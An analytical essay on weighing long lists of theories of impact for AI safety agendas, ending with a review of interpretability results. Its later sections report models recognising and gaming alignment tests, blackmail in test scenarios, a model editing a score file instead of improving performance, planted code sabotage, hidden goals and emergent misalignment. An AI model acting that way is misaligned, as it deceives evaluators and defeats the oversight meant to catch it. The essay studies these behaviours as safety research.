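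Years later, people on the same forum argued about whether the essay had made them too suspicious. One critic called the essay highly speculative and gave examples of benefits that do go together: one of the best climate charities seemed to be among the best for air pollution, and meat grown from cells could help both animals and the climate. Someone else replied that these benefits are correlated, but the best option for one isn't the best for the other. Switching from coal to gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but greenhouse emissions only about twofold, while removing sulphur from diesel does a lot for air quality and little for the climate. A meat substitute meant to reduce animal suffering should probably replace chicken, whereas one meant to help the climate should replace beef.

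The critic then made the narrower claim that if something is clearly the best option for one aim and very good for a second, it will probably be good for a related third, and that this matters most when direct evidence about the third is poor. This seems reasonable to me and is compatible with Lewis's argument. The person who replied also agreed that it can make sense to choose a project for its combined benefits, even if it isn't the best for any single aim.

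Figures in a climate policy paper, which its author quoted in a comment on Lewis's essay, suggest that one option may sometimes serve two goals well. The paper argues for fighting poverty and climate change through separate projects, because it would be suspicious if the best way to do one were also the best way to do the other. It recommends protecting Brazilian rainforest at an average cost of $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But it also cites a trial that paid Ugandan farmers to conserve their forests, which gave them an income and prevented emissions at $0.46 per tonne. A single trial is weak evidence about a large programme, and its result may not hold elsewhere. Still, anyone relying on the rule that separate projects are better should have checked why the combined one looked so much cheaper.

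### Evidence that someone has filtered

A motivated searcher also decides which of her findings to publish. *Filtered evidence* is evidence passed on by someone who chose which items to show, and its meaning depends on how they chose. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a coin that lands either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time, with each bias equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

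He says that the chance of a bias towards heads could then be almost anything, depending on why the person reported those flips. Three possible rules give very different answers:

| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Always report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 89% |
| Report three randomly chosen heads if there are at least three | 59% |
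| Report every head | 6% |

Three heads are good evidence under the first rule, because it doesn't depend on the results. They are weak evidence under the second, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70 per cent of the time. Under the third, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. The compiler of a longlist is usually closest to the second rule. He reports routes that seem to work and leaves out the rest, and readers don't know how many he left out.

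In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky described how a listener's confidence should change during a speech by someone paid to argue for a conclusion. It should start at 50 per cent and rise with each point, because each one shows that the speaker had more to offer. It should then fall sharply at "Therefore", when the listener learns that no more points are coming. Readers of a finished longlist already know that it has ended, so they should ask whether twenty routes is more or fewer than they would expect for a worthless agenda. Even a large number may be disappointing if the compiler was trying hard.

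Another commenter added that people usually present their best arguments first, so a weak opening is already a bad sign. He also thought that a clever speaker with strong evidence would try to combine it into a single case, so a series of small points can be evidence against the conclusion. This is a much stronger reason to be suspicious of a long list in a funding application, where the applicant wants to persuade, than of one in a catalogue, whose compiler would list the items separately however strong they were.

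*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that filtering stops working under some conditions. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their products but can't lie about it, and quality runs from 1 to 10. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was of average quality, 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would gain by proving it. The remaining silent sellers would average only 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would then prove their quality too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 gain nothing from proof, so buyers can infer the worst from silence.

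Milgrom's argument requires buyers to know what the seller could have disclosed. Readers of a longlist generally don't. If a compiler mentions no failed tests of a route, the compiler may have left them out, or nobody may have tested the route. A funder can get closer to Milgrom's conditions by asking every applicant the same questions, such as which routes anyone has tested and what happened. A refusal to answer would then count against the applicant.

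Both of Yudkowsky's posts also warn against using the idea to dismiss unwelcome arguments. In *The Bottom Line*, he says that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the Sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, he says that someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the strongest points on her own side already, so she can't assume the speaker is hiding others and should take the argument at face value. Selective argument is most dangerous to someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side. A student who has read only Nanda's list should be more cautious than an experienced critic who finds an unfamiliar route on it.

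### The optimizer's curse

An honest compiler with no preferred conclusion can also produce an exaggerated list. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called a related problem in decision-making *the optimizer's curse*. People who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average, because that option is likely to be one they overestimated.

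Suppose twenty routes are each worth 3 units, and an honest assessor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units. The highest of her twenty estimates will be about 6.7 on average, compared with about 5.3 if she assessed only five routes. So the best item on a longer list tends to look better, even though every route is worth the same.

A plausibility check has a similar effect on a whole list. Suppose spurious routes are worth nothing, the assessor's estimates are typically off by 1 unit, and she keeps the 20 per cent that look best. The estimates for those she keeps will average 1.4 units. In the worked example, the 19 spurious items would therefore seem to be worth about 27 units in total. Padding doesn't change the agenda's real value, but it can greatly inflate an estimate made by adding up the items.

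Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one expected before making it, and to move less certain estimates further. If the typical error is as large as the real differences between routes, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and the average for such routes. A route that looks worth 7 units when the average is 3 should then count as 5. This correction depends on a sensible average, which an enthusiast may also overestimate.

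### Too many grounds of appeal

Judges have long experience with lists from people paid to argue for a conclusion, and they tend to dislike appeal briefs that claim fifteen errors by the trial court. They dislike them even though such a brief is a disjunctive case, in which the appellant often needs to establish only one serious error.

The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). David Barnes had been convicted of robbery, and his appointed lawyer, Michael Melinger, listed seven claims of error he might raise on appeal. Melinger argued only three in his brief, and Barnes later complained that he had left out others Barnes had asked for. The Court held that a lawyer has no constitutional duty to raise every arguable claim the client requests. It quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1951 that legal contentions, "like the currency, depreciate through over-issue".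 Jackson thought that judges become less receptive as the number of alleged errors grows, because "multiplicity hints at lack of confidence in any one".

Other courts have reacted the same way. In *Carpinet v. Mitchell* (2004), quoted in IMLA's *Errors on Appeal* (2014), a Pennsylvania court criticised an appellant who had claimed 24 errors in the lower court and still claimed 15 on appeal. It said weak claims tend to detract from those that might win. In *United States v. Bansal*, Judge Ruggero Aldisert faced briefs with about 75 issues and wrote that the court would address only those it considered worth discussing. His opinion still ran to 69 pages, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Limit Your Issues on Appeal* (2011).

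One practical reason for this is that a weak claim takes time away from a strong one. The Supreme Court mentioned page limits and oral arguments that often last only fifteen minutes. Another is that judges have a fair idea of how many real errors to expect. The Daily Journal's *Bah Humbug* complains about briefs with 10, 15 or even 25 arguments and advises lawyers to choose their best three to five, because a trial is unlikely to contain more fatal errors than that. If so, a brief that alleges 25 errors almost certainly contains at least twenty bad claims.

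Nobody has a comparable figure for research agendas. A general technology might have twenty real uses, so a list of twenty isn't as obviously padded as a brief alleging 25 fatal errors. A researcher posting a list online also has no page limit. A funding application that someone must read in an hour is more like a brief, because the applicant has a stake in the decision and the strongest route to impact could get lost.

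The judges' practice also doesn't show that a weak claim makes a strong one less true. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result in *Jones v. Barnes*, but thought lawyers had an ethical duty to argue any reasonable claim the client insisted on after hearing their advice. In *Larry Gene Heath v. Charlie Jones, Warden*, Judge Edmondson wrote that the number of issues a lawyer raises is a poor measure of the quality of the lawyer's work. He thought good lawyers could tell strong arguments from weak ones and had the courage to leave out unnecessary ones.

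### Lists that are meant to be long

A list of theories of impact can be long simply because it was brainstormed. People who brainstorm put off judging their ideas, because an idea that sounds silly may lead to a good one. Someone who spends an afternoon writing down every use of interpretability that colleagues have mentioned, as Nanda did, will produce a long list whether or not he wants to defend the field.

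The worked example supports this reply. Suppose the researcher applies a second, stricter check to her 23 items, which 80 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the spurious ones pass. She will have about five items left, of which about three will be real. The wide first search produced many spurious items, but that did no harm because she checked them again. The mistake is to treat the 23 items as if they had already passed the second check.

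Starting with a conclusion isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. A mathematician's wish to prove a theorem doesn't make the proof less valid. *Against the Bottom Line* argues that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasoning that supports it and then check that reasoning. It argues that bias does its damage mainly in the last step, when people stop checking too early or keep repairing the arguments for the side they prefer. One reply was that a conclusion someone can still drop isn't really a "bottom line", because they haven't finished deciding what to believe.

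Another commenter on that post described an important decision she had first made almost at random. She spent several hours imagining how she would defend it to family, friends and colleagues, and found this surprisingly hard. She then tried defending the alternative, found that easier, and changed her mind. She had searched for reasons to support a conclusion, but the search could still show that the conclusion was weak. Someone compiling a list of theories of impact could do the same by spending an afternoon on the best case for funding something else.

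### Telling the two apart

A reader checking whether a list came from a motivated search can start by asking whether the reasons came before the choice of work. If someone listed several problems, compared methods for solving them and then chose interpretability, her reasons could have affected the choice. They may only explain why she stayed if she had already worked on interpretability for years before finding them. That order is weak evidence of a motivated search by itself, because people often learn good reasons for their work by doing it.

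Lewis suggests comparing people who came across the opera before they thought about human welfare with people who thought about welfare first. If the first group were much more likely to call the opera best for welfare, bias would be a likely explanation. A similar test in AI safety could compare people who began as interpretability researchers with people who began by worrying about deceptive AI and then looked for a method. Those who began in interpretability might still have better information, so Lewis suggests checking whether insiders are good at predicting how general expert opinion will change.

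He also considers which way people move when they change their minds. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than the other way. He notes that this could mean that better-informed people choose far-future causes, or only that almost everyone hears about global poverty first. The same problem would affect a count of researchers who move into or out of interpretability, since students tend to hear about popular fields early.

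Another sign is whether the compiler ever removes items. The researcher in the worked example rejected 77 of her 100 candidates, so a compiler who checks ideas even loosely should have plenty of rejects to show. She could publish a few silly ones for appearance's sake, so dropping an item she used to defend is more convincing, especially if she said beforehand what result would make her drop it. If a list has only ever grown, although experiments have gone badly for some of its routes, its compiler is probably not using the evidence to decide what stays on it.

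Finally, the routes should affect what work people do. Lewis noticed that people who started to value animal charities for their effects on the far future still recommended the same animal projects. A team that expects to help through regulation should care whether an outside inspector could use its tools without much help from the developer. A team that expects to catch deceptive models should test its tools on models trained to deceive. If a team adds both routes to its list and carries on with the same experiments, it probably added them to justify work it had already chosen.

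Basic research is a partial exception, because one experiment can serve many possible uses and the researchers may not know which will matter. But they still have to choose between experiments, and a funder can ask what they would do differently if a particular route were removed from the list. If they would do the same work whichever route was removed, the list did not influence their choice.

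## From a list of routes to the value of an agenda

A funder can't judge what an agenda is worth just from knowing that some route will probably work, because that route might achieve very little. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin summarised Nanda's change of mind about interpretability as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". If the first means a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 units of benefit, and the second a 50 per cent chance of 40 units, both have an expected value of 20 units, although the second is 25 times as likely to work.

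A route that works may also achieve only what other people would have achieved without it. The research could do harm, and the same people and money might accomplish more elsewhere. One formula covers most of this:

V = (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ) − D − H

V is the value of the agenda. For each route, p is the chance that it works and g is its gain over the baseline, averaged over the cases where it works. D is the benefit that the sum counts twice because two routes would prevent the same harm, and H is the expected harm from the research. The agenda is worth choosing if V exceeds the value of the best alternative use of the same people and money, estimated the same way.

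### An example with three routes and one harm

Suppose an agenda has three routes, with benefits in made-up units:

| Route | Chance of working | Benefit if it works | Baseline | Gain | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing for deception | 10% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Speeding up other safety research | 30% | 30 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Forecasting sudden jumps in ability | 20% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 1 |

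The last column adds up to 11 units. Ignoring the baselines would give a total of 29 and move forecasting from last place to a tie with auditing for first.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that auditing and faster research both work, and that 20 units of their gains then come from preventing the same accidents. The deduction for double counting is 1 unit (0.05 × 20). Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a developer trusts a faulty tool and releases a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back, causing 60 units of harm. The expected harm is 3 units (0.05 × 60), so the agenda is worth 7 units (11 − 1 − 3).

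If forecasting is independent of the other two routes, there is a 48 per cent chance that at least one of the three works. But a funder who could get 9 units by spending the same money on behavioural tests should fund the tests instead. If those tests would do much less to catch deception than she thought, so that the baseline for auditing was 20 units instead of 60, the agenda would be worth 11 units and would be the better choice.

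### Whether another method would do the job

Segerie's first general objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is that nearly anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. If so, interpretability adds little on most routes, however likely they are to work.

Segerie's main example is deception. He doubts that a model could plan a disaster in a single pass through its network, so he expects the first dangerous systems to reason in written English, which developers could read. Fabien Roger, who wrote about this hypothesis, gave it a 20 per cent chance, while Segerie gave it about 60. Suppose catching deception is worth 100 units, and reading the model's reasoning catches it only if the hypothesis is true. A perfect interpretability tool would then add 40 units on Segerie's estimate and 80 on Roger's.

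Segerie had quoted Evan Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability. Hubinger replied in the comments that the alternatives looked even harder. A model need not write down its deception in a recognisable form, and if it did, training it to stop might only teach it to hide the deception better. With interpretability, Hubinger thought, developers might be able to select directly for the kinds of thinking they want. He also expected good behavioural tests to need interpretability. If he is right, part of Segerie's baseline depends on the research Segerie wants to replace.

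Hubinger's reply is a good reason to lower the baseline, but it doesn't make interpretability more likely to work. If every method of catching deception is very hard, a working tool would be a large gain but is unlikely to be found. His worry about teaching a model to hide its deception also applies to interpretability tools used in training, as Nanda's doubts about that route suggest.

Segerie's objection also compares methods as if a developer could use only one. Suppose behavioural tests catch 90 of every 100 deceptive models and an interpretability tool catches 50. If the tool catches five of the ten models that the tests miss, using both reduces the number that get through from ten to five. If the tests already catch all 50, the tool adds nothing. Even when the tool helps, the funder has to compare it with spending the same money on the tests. If that would raise the number they catch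 from 90 to 96, only four models would get through, and improving the tests would be slightly better than adding the tool.

The gain also has to come from *further* research. Segerie's favourite theory of impact for interpretability was outreach, because the subject makes an engaging introduction to AI safety for technical students. But he already had enough material for ten hours of classes and didn't need more, so new research would add almost nothing to this route, even though it works.

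Other critics argue that no method of interpretability can succeed. One argument is that a capable model could hide its deception from any inspection. A defender can reply that this is possible in principle, but that trained networks are not arbitrary programs. Engineers verify many of the programs that people write, even though no procedure can verify every possible program. Another argument is that nobody could understand a large network neuron by neuron. But detecting deception may not require that, just as an engineer can tell whether a bridge is stable without tracking every crystal in the steel.

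One plausible scenario in which interpretability helps is enough to answer an argument that no such scenario exists. It shows that the chance of success isn't zero, which supports doing some interpretability research, but it doesn't show whether the field should do more of it than of other work. It also doesn't answer the worry that dangerous AI will arrive before the tools are ready, since tools that would work with more time could still come too late.

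### One programme for many goals

Segerie's second objection is that interpretability tries to serve too many goals at once. He thinks people should pursue each goal directly, because a programme designed for several goals will serve each one poorly. For example, he thinks the 2023 public statement on AI risk did more to help people coordinate than interpretability probably ever will.

Whether he is right depends partly on how much of the work the routes share. Suppose a general interpretability tool takes six researchers to build and two more to adapt to each route, while pursuing a route directly takes five. One route then takes eight researchers with the tool and five without it. Two routes take ten either way, and three take twelve with the tool and fifteen without it. So the tool saves effort only if it has at least three real uses, and a funder persuaded by a padded list could pay for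 a tool that has only one.

Adapting the tool could also take much more work than this. An audit that certifies a model as safe has to cover nearly all of the model, while forecasting sudden jumps requires an account of how abilities develop during training. If each route needs its own tool, little of the work is shared and Segerie's advice is sound. He later thought this objection was less important, though he still recommended separating goals and working on each directly.

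### Counting the harms

Segerie's third objection is that interpretability could do harm. He argues that a list of theories of impact should explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, not just list the benefits.

One possible harm is faster progress in AI's abilities. Segerie thinks insights about models are easier to use for improving performance than safety, because performance has clear measures. He says research on induction heads has already led to better model designs, and he cites a paper that made models run faster with a method very similar to the *logit lens*, an interpretability technique for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its computation. But that paper didn't cite the logit lens, so its method may have been developed independently.

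Harms therefore need a baseline too. If other researchers would have made the same discovery at about the same time, making it first through interpretability did little damage. Peter Barnett, whom Segerie quotes, had seen only two papers that used interpretability to improve language models, both from the same lab, and thought most progress came from trying different designs. But a conversation with colleagues raised the possibility that this would change. As models grow, trial and error becomes more expensive, and researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

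The other main harm is false confidence. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda also sees some risk that people will rely on interpretability too much. Suppose ten models would each cause a disaster, but a developer prevents seven of the disasters by restricting what all the models can do. A new tool then detects six of the dangerous models. If the developer withholds those six and lifts the restrictions on the other four because they passed, there will be four disasters instead of three. If it keeps the restrictions on those four, the expected number falls to 1.2. Whether the tool helps therefore depends on what the developer does with the models that pass.

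Interpretability is most likely to speed up AI progress if it succeeds, and most likely to create false confidence if it fails without anyone noticing. An agenda can therefore have negative value even if all its routes fail, and a funder who counts harms only when a route works will underestimate them.

Segerie's "main problem" with interpretability was that it reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous AI first and then make it safe. Richard Ngo replied that he strongly opposed arguments against doing useful work because it might encourage others to do bad things. He said such arguments can be right in theory, but in practice the perfect is often the enemy of the good. Segerie answered that people still have to weigh the good against the bad. That seems right as a method, but he didn't estimate how much interpretability would encourage anyone to build dangerous AI, and his objection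 is hard to weigh without an estimate.

### What the same people would do otherwise

In another reply, a commenter accepted that interpretability had been useful, but said the question was now how much one more hour of it would help compared with an hour of other research. The answer depends on which researcher is spending the hour.

Segerie thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. At ARENA, a training programme for AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Someone who had run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and group work. He also said he had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If he would otherwise have done nothing for AI safety, the field lost very little by his working on interpretability.

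Senior researchers at large AI companies could give up much more by working on interpretability. Segerie pointed out that interpretability needs little computing power or prestige, so people can do it elsewhere. He wanted Google DeepMind to use its prestige for technical papers that would help governments and companies coordinate. Another commenter warned against treating researchers as interchangeable, because people do better work on problems that excite them and give quick feedback. A funder who moves an enthusiastic interpretability researcher to governance should therefore expect less from her than from someone who chose governance.

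### How dependence can reverse a ranking

Suppose a funder has to choose between two agendas. Agenda A has one route with a 15 per cent chance of working. Agenda B has ten routes with a 3 per cent chance each. Any of these routes would be worth 100 units over the baseline, and neither agenda has any harms. The ranking depends on whether B's routes share a precondition and on whether a second success adds anything:

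| | A | B, independent routes | B, all routes need one 10% precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one route works | 15% | 26% | 10% |
| Value if a second success adds nothing | 15 | 26 | 10 |
| Value if every success adds 100 units | 15 | 30 | 30 |

If all the routes would prevent the same catastrophe, a second success adds nothing. B is then better than A if its routes are independent, and worse if they share the precondition. If each route would prevent a different harm, B is worth 30 units either way. So to reverse the ranking, a critic has to show both that B's routes fail together and that their benefits overlap.

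B falls behind A only if the precondition is also fairly unlikely to hold. If each of B's routes still has a 3 per cent chance overall, the precondition's chance must be below about 18 per cent.

### Diversifying within an agenda and across agendas

Defenders of an agenda with many routes may call it a diversified bet, which is accurate only if the routes are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Ten routes that all need the same tool are poorly diversified, much like an investment in ten companies that all sell parts to one carmaker.

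Suppose a funder can either put all her money into one agenda with ten routes that share the 10 per cent precondition, or divide it among ten agendas with one route each and unrelated preconditions. If every route has a 3 per cent chance of working either way, spreading the money raises the chance of at least one success from 10 per cent to 26 per cent.

But each of the ten agendas gets only a tenth of the money. If that lowers its chance of success from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one works is only about 10 per cent, and the funder has gained nothing. Spreading the money therefore helps only if each agenda keeps more than a third of its chance of success on a tenth of the budget. This is plausible where a few people can test the main idea cheaply, but not where the work needs a large team or expensive equipment to produce anything.

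*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) identified eight research areas that experts considered very important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years. They include understanding how language models reason and eliciting latent knowledge, both of which overlap with interpretability. A funder who divided a modest budget equally among all research areas might achieve little in these eight. Large funders still spread their money. The paper mentions that Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas in one call for proposals, an average of about $1.9 million each.

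The agendas also have to fail for different reasons. Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety gives a theory of change for most agendas, which often shows what they depend on. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity could work even if the written reasoning is misleading, so combining them with monitoring is better than combining two ways of reading internal activity. But both need a developer who acts on the warnings. Filtering dangerous information out of the training data needs neither faithful reasoning nor a response to warnings, although someone has to do the filtering. If ten agendas all depended on the same precondition, and it had a 10 per cent chance of being met, dividing the money among them would leave the chance that any of them succeeds at 10 per cent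 or less.

A small funder doesn't have to diversify her own grants. If others already fund plenty of interpretability, she can make the whole field more robust by giving everything to one neglected agenda that would still be useful if interpretability failed.

### Comparing agendas fairly

The length of a list depends heavily on how long people searched, so a long list for one agenda is hard to compare with a rival agenda that has no list. A fairer exercise would use the same time, budget and level of detail for each agenda. People who favour each agenda would take part, and they would spend as long listing harms as benefits. They should then merge overlapping items and estimate the baselines, because equal effort can still produce two padded lists.

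Critics can be unfair in the opposite direction. Segerie examined the routes for interpretability in detail but mostly just named the alternatives he preferred. Ngo complained that Segerie hadn't argued for their value, and Segerie agreed that he had yet to make the positive case for governance. Ngo also thought most coordination research was shallow, since it helps people act now but doesn't teach them how to do better in the long run. Segerie's post can therefore lower a reader's estimate of interpretability's value, but it gives little reason to raise the estimate for anything else.

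The survey by O'Brien and colleagues treats agendas more evenly. It asked 53 experts about 105 areas of technical research, and each expert rated only the areas they knew. For each area, they rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and how much they agreed that $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The survey multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

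Evaluating deception and similar behaviour scored 20.2. Two areas close to interpretability, understanding how language models reason and validating interpretability methods, each scored 17.5. A long list of routes could not raise an area's score directly, and the fixed budget made the areas easier to compare. But the first statement didn't include a baseline, so an area could score highly even if other people would solve its problems anyway. The survey didn't include a rating of harms either, although one respondent worried that the top-ranked area, which includes forecasting new abilities, could also help people build more capable AI.

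The scores also aren't expected values, because an area a thousand times more important than another can get an importance rating at most five times as high. Many averages come from very few people. Only three people rated the importance of understanding how models reason, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the area's score would have fallen to 16.3, below the area in fifteenth place. Most of the invited experts had also published in the areas concerned, and because the survey was anonymous, its organisers couldn't check whether people favoured their own field.

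Arb Research spent only about two hours on each agenda for its 2025 review. Besides a theory of change, many entries list the problems that the agenda would affect if it succeeded, which helps reveal overlap. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only six to the difficulty of building AI that accepts correction. A funder considering a 25th agenda for the first problem should ask what it would add to the other 24. The count alone doesn't show this, since all 24 might fail. The entries describe what would happen if an agenda succeeded, but a funder still has to estimate how likely success is.

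*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chooses projects by starting from the goal. The team considers everything it could do to help advanced AI go well, keeps the options that seem necessary for a good outcome, and from those selects the ones that suit interpretability researchers better than other people. The last step takes some account of the baseline, because it excludes work that others could do just as well. This is a sensible way for an interpretability team to choose projects, but a funder deciding whether to hire more interpretability researchers or more governance researchers would have to compare the best projects in both fields.

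## What has come of the interpretability routes since 2022

Researchers have now tried several of the routes on Nanda's list, which allows a rough test of the robustness reading. On that reading, the routes fail for different reasons, so some should have produced results even where others failed. By late 2026 some had, mostly in weaker forms than Nanda described, and his own team had given up trying to understand models completely.

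### Auditing models before release

The clearest result for auditing comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The model misbehaved in 0 per cent of the alignment tests, which was unexpectedly good. But it had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

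Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded by *steering* the model, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity while the model runs. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

Interpretability helped here, because the behavioural tests alone had given the wrong answer. More realistic tests might have worked too, but the model could recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of making them. The pattern may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda's team doubted this but thought it was important to check.

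No item on the 2022 list describes repairing a behavioural test. The work began when someone wondered how steering the model towards treating its situation as real use would change its behaviour, and found that it blackmailed people more often. This fits Ngo's argument that people can't foresee the main uses of new science, although the result is clearly close to auditing.

Anthropic has since developed a tool that lists words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in activity there would affect activity at the final layer, for the current word and later ones. It averages this over a thousand prompts:

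J = average of (∂ final-layer activity ÷ ∂ activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J estimates that activity's typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step then converts the estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the readout.

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether the words in the readout matter to the model's reasoning. Researchers asked the model for the number of legs on an animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout, although the model wrote only "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6".

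The summary gives three examples of what the lens adds to an audit. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a reason and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It never did, but the readout included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This agrees with the steering result, and the behavioural test alone was again misleading.

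The lens added less in the second example, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. Anyone who checked the file could have caught this. The lens contributed evidence of intent, because "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model wrote the false values.

In the third, researchers had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. Its readout contained "secretly" and "fraud" even on requests where the code looked unremarkable, while an unmodified model's readout contained nothing similar. A code reviewer could easily miss this kind of sabotage, so the lens could help a lot. However, unlike real auditors, the researchers knew what they had planted.

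Real auditors would also need to know how often the lens flags honest answers. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of sabotaged answers and 1 per cent of honest ones, and one answer in 500 is sabotaged. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged answers would be sabotaged. That might be good enough for choosing which answers to inspect, but not for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

Anthropic's results also bear on the 2022 disagreement about whether a model could disguise its internal activity. Nanda had argued that even an expert deceiver would have had no practice at this. When researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept appeared less strongly than when they told it to think about it, but much more strongly than when they never mentioned it. This suggests that Claude had some control over its internal activity, but not much. Nanda's opponents had replied that a model could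 misbehave from habit, without a deceptive thought at the crucial moment. When the researchers removed the patterns the lens reads, Claude could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still spoke fluently and recalled facts. A habit of deception that needed no deliberate reasoning might also escape the lens.

In another 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Nanda's team thought this was great work and listed extracting a hidden goal among the successes of interpretability tools. But it noted that the investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Auditors may have no such documents for a model that developed its goal by accident.

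### Tracing misbehaviour to its cause

OpenAI used interpretability to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each set covering one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

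To find out why, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate *features* (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They picked about 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misbehaviour. The strongest was most active on lines spoken by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models.

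The toxic persona feature could also give an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, while behavioural tests still showed 0 per cent misalignment. The tests first detected misalignment when 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad. This is good evidence for the route in which developers check a training run early.

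The advantage over behavioural methods is smaller elsewhere in the study. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, so a reader could have found a similar clue without looking inside the models. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test, but other behavioural tests found more deception in it.

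The remedy was to train the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, which left only one ambiguous bad answer. It didn't depend on interpretability, and developers could have discovered it by trial and error.

Wang and colleagues called this a relatively easy audit, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They also searched for features whose activation had increased, using the training data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were in the top 100. But they did not show that they could tell which of the 100 mattered without a test for the misbehaviour.

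Outside researchers have found similar results. At the University of Bonn, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with publicly available weights. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona patterns before the model was trained to misbehave, which makes it more likely that the patterns are a cause of the misbehaviour and don't just describe it.

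### Changing what models learn

Some researchers have used interpretability during training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom Nanda's team supervised, worked on cases where every training example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. After several failed attempts, they found they could block the patterns for unwanted concepts while the model trained. Among other things, this prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data.

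Gurnee and colleagues used their findings to train a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations even without an interruption, although nobody had trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its readout, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

This is promising for the route of intervening on training, but it may make auditing harder. Once training has filled a model's readout with "honest", finding the word there is weaker evidence that the model is honest. Nanda raised the same general worry in 2022. The removal experiment suggests that the words influenced this model's behavior, but a developer would have to repeat the experiment on each new model.

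### Where interpretability has disappointed

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any of a model's internal activity readable. That would have helped on almost every route. The team mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders' features reproduced the model's activity and how few were active at once. Better scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew how much accuracy an auditor or anyone else would need.

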